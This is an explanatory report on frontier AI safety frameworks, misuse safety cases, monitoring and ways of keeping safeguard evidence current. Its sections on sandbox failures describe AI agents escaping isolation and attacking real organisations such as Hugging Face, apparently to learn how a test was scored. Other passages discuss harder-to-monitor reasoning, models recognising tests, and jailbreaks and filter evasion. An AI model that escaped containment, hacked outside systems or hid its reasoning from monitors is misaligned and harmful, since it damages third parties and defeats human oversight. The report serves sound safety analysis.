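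The EU code has the firmest consequence. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and if they find that their risk is no longer acceptable by their own criteria, they must act on the model itself, up to recalling it. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* states that, for its most capable models, OpenAI commits under EU rules to reconsider at least every six months whether its reports need updating. A single published jailbreak could defeat a safeguard overnight, so the duty to react to new evidence matters more than the six-month review.

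OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address these legal duties and those in California. It overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework*, which the company keeps for its own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore fall short under one document and pass under the other.

### How the frameworks score

In December 2025 the research group SaferAI compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 weighted criteria. The most important ones for safeguards link three quantities:

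- A *risk tolerance* is the most harm the developer will accept, given as a probability and a severity.
- A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a test of laboratory knowledge.
- A *key control indicator* is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests that it stops.

If the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a matching value. The developer should use a risk model to explain why that pair of values keeps residual risk below the tolerance, and add a margin for surprises. If the safeguard cannot reach the required value, the developer should pause. For the petrol tank, the risk indicator is the frequency of overfilling, the control indicator is the shut-off's PFD, and the tolerance is one fatal fire in 100,000 years.

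Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the shortfall without solving open research problems. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, which is needed to calculate how effective a safeguard must be.

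Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and looked more at whether commitments were present than at how good they were. The scoring also involved judgement. A low score therefore shows that an outsider can't check whether a company's safeguards are strong enough, but not that they are weak.

The lack of detail also affects enforcement. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to consider appropriate measures is much harder to violate than a promise to stop 99 of every 100 harmful requests, so a law of this kind encourages vague wording unless it also says what a framework must contain.

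### Turning testers' effort into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could fill in the missing numbers. It describes a hypothetical company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. The company wants to show that, with its safeguards, the model adds less than a chosen amount of risk.

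1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm.
2. Paid testers try to get the safeguarded model to fulfil them. The company records how long each tester spends and how many requests succeed.
3. A separate group estimates how much time a banned user would lose in getting a new account, and the company adds this to the totals.
4. The company combines the results into a curve that shows how much extra time a novice would need.
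5. It feeds the curve into a model of who would attempt the harm, how long they would persist and how likely they would be to succeed.

The last step assumes that safeguards only cost a novice time. If *t* is the time the work would take with an unprotected model and *E* is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards, then:

chance of success after *t* + *E* with safeguards = chance of success after *t* without them

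Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 novices a year make a serious attempt. With a model that has no safeguards, the work takes 60 days, three in ten novices persist that long, and one in a hundred of those succeeds. That gives 20 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.06 successes a year. If safeguards add 40 days and only one in ten novices would persist for 100, the figure falls to 0.02. Without any AI, the figure would be 0.01. The model therefore adds 0.05 successes a year without safeguards and 0.01 with them.

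In this example the safeguards reduce the added risk by a factor of five, less than the tenfold minimum for SIL 1. The result also depends heavily on how many novices would persist for 100 days, which the testers did not measure. If two in ten would, the added risk is 0.03, three times as high. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and its main benefit is that critics can see which number to dispute.

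Testing by a small group can also miss jailbreaks that users later find. Suppose one person searching for a week has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a jailbreak that works on every request. Twenty testers working for ten weeks have about a 2 per cent chance of finding it between them. If users then spend a total of 50,000 weeks searching after release, somebody will almost certainly find it. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the testers continue for as long as the model is in use. The testers may search the internet for other people's discoveries and buy them where a novice could. The risk estimate is updated with each new finding, and the company must correct any problem within a month.

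### One month to respond

A month's delay is safe only if the risk would stay below the limit for the whole month even if every safeguard stopped working on the first day, and the safety case makes this an explicit condition. The depot's allowance of nine hours a year without its shut-off came from the same kind of calculation.

The condition can hold because serious misuse attempts take time. When safeguards fail suddenly, novices already partway through an attempt speed up, and the rate of successful attempts rises over months. In a simulation with example parameters, Clymer and colleagues found that risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. A company that responds within one month would have two months to spare.

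Clymer and colleagues describe the month as an arbitrary placeholder, and it could be too long. Suppose that risk starts at half the limit and climbs steadily to reach it in three months. The response begins only when the developer notices the problem, so if a small group kept a jailbreak to itself for ten weeks, a month-long response would end after risk had passed the limit. A higher starting point would also leave less time. If risk started at nine tenths of the limit and climbed at the same rate, it would reach the limit in 18 days. A developer that wants a month to respond has to start far enough below the limit to absorb a month of rising risk, just as the depot needed a better shut-off to have time for repairs.

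The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak does not prompt more people to attempt misuse. That is doubtful if the jailbreak spreads on social media, and more attempts would shorten the three months.

Restricting the model does not take back what people have already learned from it. In the risk model, each novice makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains nothing from making more. But with a reliable jailbreak, somebody might collect months of answers in a weekend and keep working after the company closes the account. The company could then respond within its one-month limit and still prevent very little of the harm from people who acted early.

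Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach probably fails when a few requests are enough to cause harm or when damage follows within days, and they leave such cases to future research. Cyberattacks can cause damage that quickly. The approach also requires the developer to be able to cut off access, so it does not cover models whose files anyone can download.

Finally, the company has to be able to act. Withdrawing a widely used model would be expensive and disrupt customers, and staff who have never done it may need more than a month to agree on it. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release. OpenAI's 2025 framework lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous safeguard testing. Such testing can reveal a failed safeguard, but it gives managers no practice in restricting a product.

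### Isolation that failed

Release conditions do not protect against harm a model causes while its developer is still testing it. To prevent such harm, developers isolate the model in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment without access to outside systems. In 2026, sandboxes failed at two companies.

On 11 July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

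Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In one case, a malicious software package had run on 15 systems.

A third failure followed on 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training used a network configuration error to reach the live internet, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

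| Failure | When the developer knew | What it paused |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Training of models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August |
| Anthropic, from April | By 30 July, when it disclosed the breaches | Outside tests of hacking ability; riskier training environments, for several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Training and testing of its most capable models, for 11 days |

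The August pauses at OpenAI had an additional cause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the July attack. The 11-day figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report that relays OpenAI's own account.

In the July and April cases, people assumed the isolation worked because they had set it up to work. Staff at the Buncefield depot made the same assumption about the high-level switch. A sandbox is also harder to judge from experience, because if a model never tries to leave, people don't learn whether it could.

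OpenAI has since begun to test for this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes training with no live internet access and several independent barriers. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out. This is a good proof test for a sandbox, but it can find only the gaps that today's strongest models are able to exploit, and the sandbox will have to contain their more capable successors.

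OpenAI also replayed the recorded July activity through its new monitoring. BusinessToday reports that, in the replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the September alert is better evidence because engineers built the new system after studying the July attack, and nobody had prepared for the September failure. Even so, one detection in one trial rules out only a miss rate above 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the record would not include an escape that nobody noticed.

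The September failure, two months after the one in July, shows the value of having two different controls, since the monitoring worked when the isolation did not. It also shows that OpenAI could not yet rely much on the isolation.

### When reasoning becomes harder to read

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use monitors to read it. A model that writes down a plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI calls this property *monitorability*. In September 2026 the company said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

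This is drift, as with the depot's camera model. Suppose that a monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions when the written reasoning reveals them and 70 per cent when it must rely on the actions alone. If the reasoning reveals them in eight cases out of ten, the monitor misses 10 per cent. If a new model's reasoning reveals them in only five cases out of ten, the monitor misses 17.5 per cent. A test that replays old transcripts would not detect this increase.

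Clymer and colleagues' safety case has a similar weak point in its premise that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. They supported this premise partly by observing that language models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Developers therefore have to recheck the premise for each model, and they have less evidence to check it with if the model's reasoning reveals less.

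OpenAI now measures monitorability during training and before release. It also monitors models with probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity and do not depend on what the model writes. The company has not stated a minimum level of monitorability for release.

### Judgement or automatic stops

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' safety frameworks share. In practice, senior managers decide whether these conditions are met, and a failed safeguard does not automatically stop a release or a training run.

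OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves the final decision on release to the chief executive or a designee. Either can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI's framework calls for the company to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the 2025 version contains no such standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that after the finding of 7 August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let other work continue. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI named Astra its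 first Critical model on 1 September and began a limited release two days later.

Within four weeks, OpenAI itself decided that the model might be Critical, what a Critical model needs, and whether Astra had it. The company can reasonably say that it wrote the missing requirements as it learned what they should be. A supervisor at the Port Arthur refinery could extend a bypass in a similar way, but the refinery had at least written its rules before the fault occurred.

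One of the two main reasons developers give for making such decisions themselves is that they don't yet know enough to set fixed rules. Anthropic argues that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. A fixed rule could block a harmless model or allow the release of a dangerous one.

Competition can also weaken a developer's commitment to safeguards. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this unconditional promise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.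 Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. It now commits to some stricter measures only if it is confident that its competitors are taking them too.

Under OpenAI's framework, if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the other company. This reasoning has some force for misuse of AI, since an attacker whom one model refuses may use another. It does not apply to a fuel depot, because overfilling a tank is no safer when a neighbouring depot lacks a shut-off.

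Critics of Anthropic mainly object that other people had relied on its promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change openly but argues that breaking the promise makes future agreements harder, both between developers and with governments. In a second post under the same title, he describes the new version as a plan that the company can change at any time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI thinks it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it would not follow, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. It also points out that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

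The competition argument is much stronger for some decisions than for others. It applies to a long halt in developing new models, which could leave a careful company behind its competitors. It hardly applies to a broken sandbox. When OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, no competitor's behaviour made the attack less harmful. The argument is also weak for a released model whose filter has just failed, unless an equally capable model without a filter is already available. A company could switch off the affected abilities for a week without losing its competitive position.

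OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show that managers can use their judgement to stop. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days and still released new products that autumn. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in August that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. These decisions came after real organisations had been attacked or a model had reached the internet, so they are weaker evidence of what managers would do after only a worrying test result.

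In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for legislation and writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of its safety framework in November, shortly before a planned stock market listing. If so, Anthropic will be weighing its safeguards against the risks of its models just as new shareholders start to watch its revenue.

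Automatic stops are easiest to justify where a machine can recognise the failure and a mistaken stop does little harm, such as when a training run reaches the internet when it should have no connection. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a system that stops further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, without the cooperation of the individual research projects. At that speed, most of the delay in September would have been the 18 minutes before a person started to read the alert. Connecting the alert directly to the stop would remove three of those 18 minutes and the chance that the person hesitates.

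## Making permission depend on current evidence about the control

An alarm can go off at the moment a training run reaches the internet, but most controls around AI systems weaken without any such moment. Suppose a company uses a filter to block dangerous requests to its chatbot. The filter misses 1 per cent of them when the company approves it, and the company tolerates up to 2 per cent. Users keep finding new wordings that get through, which raises the miss rate by half a percentage point a month.

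The filter reaches the limit after two months. If the company tests it every quarter and restores it to 1 per cent each time, the filter is over the limit for the last month of each quarter. It misses 2.5 per cent just before each test but averages 1.75 per cent over the quarter, so a company that looked only at averages would see no problem. If nobody tested and restored it, it would miss 7 per cent after a year.

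### Alternatives to a single approval

A company can keep an approval current in several ways:

- *Calendar review*: staff re-examine the control on fixed dates.
- *Expiry dates*: evidence counts for a stated period, and permission to operate ends with it unless somebody renews the evidence.
- *Reassessment after a change*: a new model, prompt, tool or setting obliges staff to check whether the old evidence still applies.
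- *Continuous estimation*: software updates an estimate of the control's performance as data arrive, and the company restricts operation as confidence falls.

A system whose permission to operate has an expiry date has to stop if nobody renews it, whereas a system subject only to calendar reviews keeps running after a missed review.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | Slow decline, if the review includes a fresh test | Anything between reviews, and everything if nobody holds the review |
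| Expiry dates | Evidence that nobody has renewed | Decline faster than the person who set the date expected |
| Reassessment after a change | New versions, tools and settings | Drift without any recorded change |
| Continuous estimation | Decline between tests | Failures that leave no record |

The company in the example changed nothing, so a rule that required retesting only after a change would never make it retest the filter. But if a supplier replaced the model behind the filter the day after a quarterly test, a company that retested only on fixed dates would take three months to find out whether the filter still worked. A company therefore needs at least one rule of each kind. Continuous estimation of the filter's performance can shorten the wait in both cases, provided somebody finds out which requests were dangerous, including those the filter let through.

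### The R-BED proposal

Srivastava combines these methods in R-BED, a preprint dated 5 November 2026. The framework separates the strength of the evidence that a control works from whether that evidence still applies.

A four-step ladder grades how well somebody has shown a control to work. For the filter, it would look like this:

1. *Present*: the filter is switched on and somebody has recorded it.
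2. *Designed*: a reviewer has checked that requests cannot reach the chatbot by another route and that traffic stops if the filter crashes.
3. *Observed*: the filter has met a threshold in tests, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty. The company fixed the threshold beforehand.
4. *Verified*: an independent party has checked the test evidence.

A control must move through the steps in order. A filter that misses the threshold when the company measures it stays at "designed". A team that tests its own control cannot raise it above "observed". When the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the company may credit only controls that have reached at least "observed", and Srivastava expects them to be "verified".

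An *Evidence Validity Register* tracks whether the evidence still applies. Each entry ties a test to the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and data. It also gives the date, an owner, a review date and the events that would invalidate the result. Finally, it lists the components on which the evidence depends and rates each as critical, relevant or peripheral. The default effect of a change then follows from a table:

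| The evidence treats the component as | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that the company may keep operating until a stated deadline but cannot use the old result to support a new decision. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes *unresolved*. The rules forbid full deployment while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. A permission must expire no later than the evidence behind it. If an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, so a team gains nothing by leaving the list blank.

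Srivastava works through an invented example of a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers try 25 times to force through a refund above the limit, and every attempt fails. The upper bound on the true success rate is still 13.7 per cent, above the 10 per cent maximum set for a pilot, so the tests leave open whether the agent qualifies. The company then adds an independent check on the server, and all 60 further attempts fail. This lowers the upper bound to 6.0 per cent, so the agent may handle 5 per cent of customer queries for 30 days. After a major change to the model, the company would have to repeat the refund test, but not a drill on how fast it detects problems, because the drill does not depend on the model.

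The framework does not yet deal with the combined effect of many small changes. If the company adjusts its filter ten times in a year and each patch adds 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, the rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, but no single patch triggers more than a review. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and leaves each organisation to set its own limit on cumulative change. One workable way to do this would be to compare each new version with the last version tested, instead of the one just before it. If nobody can measure the difference, the company could retest after every fifth patch.

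Another weakness of the default test schedule is that it does not depend on how quickly a control degrades. A control against severe harm is retested monthly if the evidence for it is weak or out of date, but only quarterly if it is verified, its evidence is current and the company would detect a failure quickly. The filter could qualify for quarterly testing by passing an independent test and then spend a third of its time over the limit. Srivastava offers the schedule as an illustration for organisations to adjust, and they should add the speed of degradation as a factor.

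R-BED is one author's unvalidated proposal. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses that still need testing, including whether reviewers would agree about the same record and whether teams could maintain the records at an acceptable cost. The public software does not yet include the ladder or the register.

### Confidence that changes with the data

A *dynamic safety case* uses indicators like those in UL 4600 to update confidence in its claims while the system operates. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply the idea to software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. They divide one unit of confidence in each claim into three parts:

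belief = successes ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

disbelief = failures ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

In tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. After only 23 cones, the uncertainty would have been 0.08.

Ordinary statistical updating reacts slowly after a long good record. If the detector missed the next ten cones in a row, its estimated success rate would fall only from 95.6 to 95.2 per cent, even though the misses would almost certainly mean something had broken. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore let confidence grow gradually while the measurements stay within a threshold, and reduce it at once when they do not.

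This makes the system react faster, but the resulting number no longer estimates how often the detector succeeds, so a company could not compare it directly with a limit such as 2 per cent. The company would have to determine by trial what level should restrict operation. The demonstration also took place in a simulator, where the software knew the position of every cone. On a real road, somebody would have to supply that information.

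The safety case for a general AI model contains many more claims than one for a cone detector. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns of an overload of operational data, and also that arguments are hard to revise automatically when the AI's behaviour changes and that common standards are lacking. A company could start with the few claims whose failure would stop operation.

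An overall success rate can also hide the conditions in which a control fails. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as weather and time of day. They applied the method to a model that finds people in driving images.

| Conditions | People in the images | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
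| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

A gate that required 60 per cent overall would let this model operate in fog at dawn. Twenty-two people are too few for a precise estimate, but if the model were as good in those conditions as on clear days, and each person were an independent case, it would find five or fewer of the 22 in fewer than one in 10,000 such samples. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting operation in these conditions or collecting more data there first, either of which is better than stopping the model everywhere.

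The chatbot's filter could have the same problem. If it missed 0.5 per cent of dangerous requests in English and 10 per cent in a language that accounts for one request in twenty, its overall miss rate would still be about 1 per cent, but anyone who noticed the difference could switch to the language in which the filter misses more.

CUBICS needs a lot of data. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, many of which will rarely occur. The method also assumes a fixed failure rate within each combination and weights old and new results equally, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge can produce overconfidence when performance drifts. If the filter had missed 1 per cent of 10,000 dangerous requests and then suddenly started missing 5 per cent, the combined estimate would not reach 2 per cent until another 3,333 dangerous requests had arrived, about 167 of which would have got through.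 The method is therefore better for identifying the conditions in which a control is weak than for detecting a recent decline. Giving old results less weight, as Vatn does with valve records, would speed up detection but leave even less data for rare conditions.

Outside auditors also have to decide how long their conclusions remain valid. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose certificates that state the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that automatically lose status when one of these changes materially. Auditors would examine aspects that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically.

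After a change, R-BED's register shows that a decision is needed, and a named person at the organisation makes it. These certificates, by contrast, are flagged or downgraded before the review. This protects outsiders better, because a company cannot keep its old rating by delaying the review.

Both schemes depend on how people classify changes. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger recertification, and they warn auditors against overreacting. In R-BED, a company that calls its own changes "patches" can avoid most retests. An agreed list of events that always count as major, such as a new underlying model or a tool that can spend money, would make this harder.

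### The cost of a retest

Renewing permission should require a test showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the filter misses less than 2 per cent of dangerous requests. The shortest such test is 149 trials with no misses, because a filter that misses 2 per cent would block 149 dangerous requests in a row only 4.9 per cent of the time. A filter that still misses only 1 per cent is within the limit, but it would fail this test 78 per cent of the time, because its chance of blocking all 149 requests is 0.99¹⁴⁹, or 22 per cent.

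A fairer test has to allow some misses, so it needs more trials. Suppose the company wants a sound filter to pass at least nine times in ten. It then needs the smallest number of trials *n*, with an allowance of *c* misses, that satisfies both conditions:

- if the filter misses 2 per cent, the chance of *c* or fewer misses in *n* trials is at most 0.05
- if the filter misses 1 per cent, the chance of *c* or fewer misses is at least 0.90

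The answer from the binomial distribution is 1,271 trials with at most 17 misses.

| True miss rate | Passes 149 trials with no misses | Passes 1,271 trials with up to 17 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 22% | 91% |
| 1.5% | 11% | 37% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 2.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

The filter in the example would miss 1.5 per cent after a month. It would still be within the limit but would fail the longer test 63 per cent of the time. The company may not mind, because the filter would need attention within a month anyway.

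A computer can run 1,271 requests through a filter in minutes. Most of the time goes into collecting new dangerous requests that resemble what users now send, since the old ones would not include the new wordings. If a person needs five minutes to find or write each request and check it, the test takes about 106 hours of work.

Even then, a pass shows only that the filter's miss rate is below 2 per cent on the day of the test. If the rate rises by half a percentage point a month, it could exceed the limit the next day. For the result to remain valid for a month, the test has to show a miss rate below 1.5 per cent, which takes more than three times as many trials.

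| Usual miss rate | Test must show less than | Result stays valid for | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | The day of the test | 1,271 |
| 1% | 1.5% | One month | About 4,200 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | One month | About 870 |
| 0.5% | 1% | Two months | About 2,550 |

Halving the filter's miss rate reduces the monthly test to about a fifth of its size. Singh shows that the number of trials grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin a test must detect, so a control that operates close to its limit takes many trials to check. A better filter may save more in testing than it costs.

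These periods assume that drift continues at the same speed. If drift doubled to one point a month, a result meant to last a month would last two weeks. A company should therefore give a new control a short expiry period and lengthen it only after several tests have shown how fast the control declines.

### Looking at the data more than once

Each test can be wrong, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tests. If a filter stayed at 2 per cent all year, each monthly test would have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing it, and the chance of at least one wrong pass in twelve tests would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. A filter that stayed at 1 per cent would have about a 69 per cent chance of failing at least one of the twelve longer tests.

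Wrongly passing a bad filter does the most harm when a single pass cancels earlier failures, because the company can then retest the filter until it passes. After a failure, the company should either repair the filter before retesting it or combine the new results with the old ones.

The same error can occur within a single test. Suppose a tester keeps testing until the filter has blocked 149 requests in a row. A filter that misses 2 per cent will eventually do this, after about 965 trials on average. The tester could truthfully report a clean run of 149 trials, but the run would no longer justify 95 per cent confidence.

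A *sequential test* allows the tester to look after every trial. Singh describes one that keeps a running score. To distinguish a miss rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, the tester applies these rules:

1. Add ln(0.99/0.98), or 0.0102, for each request that the filter blocks.
2. Subtract ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693, for each miss. One miss cancels about 68 blocked requests.
3. Pass the filter when the score reaches ln(1/0.05), or 3.00.

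A filter that misses at least 2 per cent throughout has no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing, however long the test continues. A filter with no misses passes after 296 trials. One that misses 1 per cent takes about 960 on average, fewer than the 1,271 in the fixed test. But a filter that misses more than about 1.44 per cent may never pass, so the company has to set a maximum number of trials. If the test reaches that limit without a pass, the result is unresolved.

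The guarantee does not cover a filter that drifts from 1 per cent to 3 per cent during the test, because its early successes could still let it pass. The tester should therefore finish the trials within days instead of spreading them over three months.

### Objections to automatic restrictions

A gate that depends on a monitor will fail if the monitor does, and a broken monitor raises no alarms. Setting an expiry date on the permission protects against this, because the permission ends even if no alarm is raised. The company can also plant known failures to test whether the monitor detects them, though a few such drills provide little evidence. In Srivastava's refund example, all ten drills led to intervention in time, which shows only that the true success rate is probably above 69 per cent.

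Even a working monitor prevents harm from fewer failures than it detects. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of failures, staff respond in time to 80 per cent of those, and the response contains the failure 80 per cent of the time. The monitor then prevents harm from 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58 per cent, of failures. A company that assumed a 90 per cent reduction in harm would underestimate the remaining harm by a factor of about four, if uncontained failures are as harmful as before.

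People may also ignore the alarms. A monthly test that required 149 clean trials would fail a sound filter about nine times a year, and staff would soon stop taking the result seriously. The longer test would wrongly fail the filter about once a year. Some systems may also produce problems faster than people can deal with them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the risks when AI agents interact.

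Fewer false alarms would help. So would a restriction that takes effect unless somebody reviews the alarm by a deadline, because ignoring the alarm would no longer keep the system running. Srivastava also requires escalation when alerts exceed what reviewers can handle, and credits human oversight only if reviewers catch planted errors at a realistic workload. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to use it.

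If a gate often stops useful work, people will look for ways around it. Stopping can also be dangerous, such as when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. The company should therefore prepare a safer way to keep operating before it needs one. For example, when the filter fails its test, the chatbot could refuse all questions on the most dangerous subjects and continue to answer the rest. Limiting access to 5 per cent of users would reduce the number of harmful answers, but dangerous requests from those users could still get through.

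Managers will sometimes need exceptions. R-BED requires each exception to have a stated reason, an approver and an expiry date. An exception does not change the status of the evidence, so a manager could keep the filter in service for a week but could not record it as having passed. This is sensible, but it may not prevent workarounds. Srivastava has not yet tested whether the rules would block unsupported decisions without also blocking many sound ones.

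Finally, the worst harms may be too rare to measure, and a company cannot wait for them to happen before finding out whether its filter works. It can instead measure how often the filter misses dangerous requests that testers send on purpose. All 1,271 trials can be tests of this kind. More reliable controls require many more trials. To distinguish a miss rate of 0.05 per cent from a limit of 0.1 per cent with the same error rates, the company would need about 25,500. Testers' requests may also differ from those of a determined attacker.

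When a company cannot collect enough evidence, R-BED treats the claim as unresolved and does not permit full deployment if the harm could be severe. This may keep some safe systems out of use. The company can make this less likely by adding a control that is easier to test, such as a server that blocks certain actions even if the AI model requests them.
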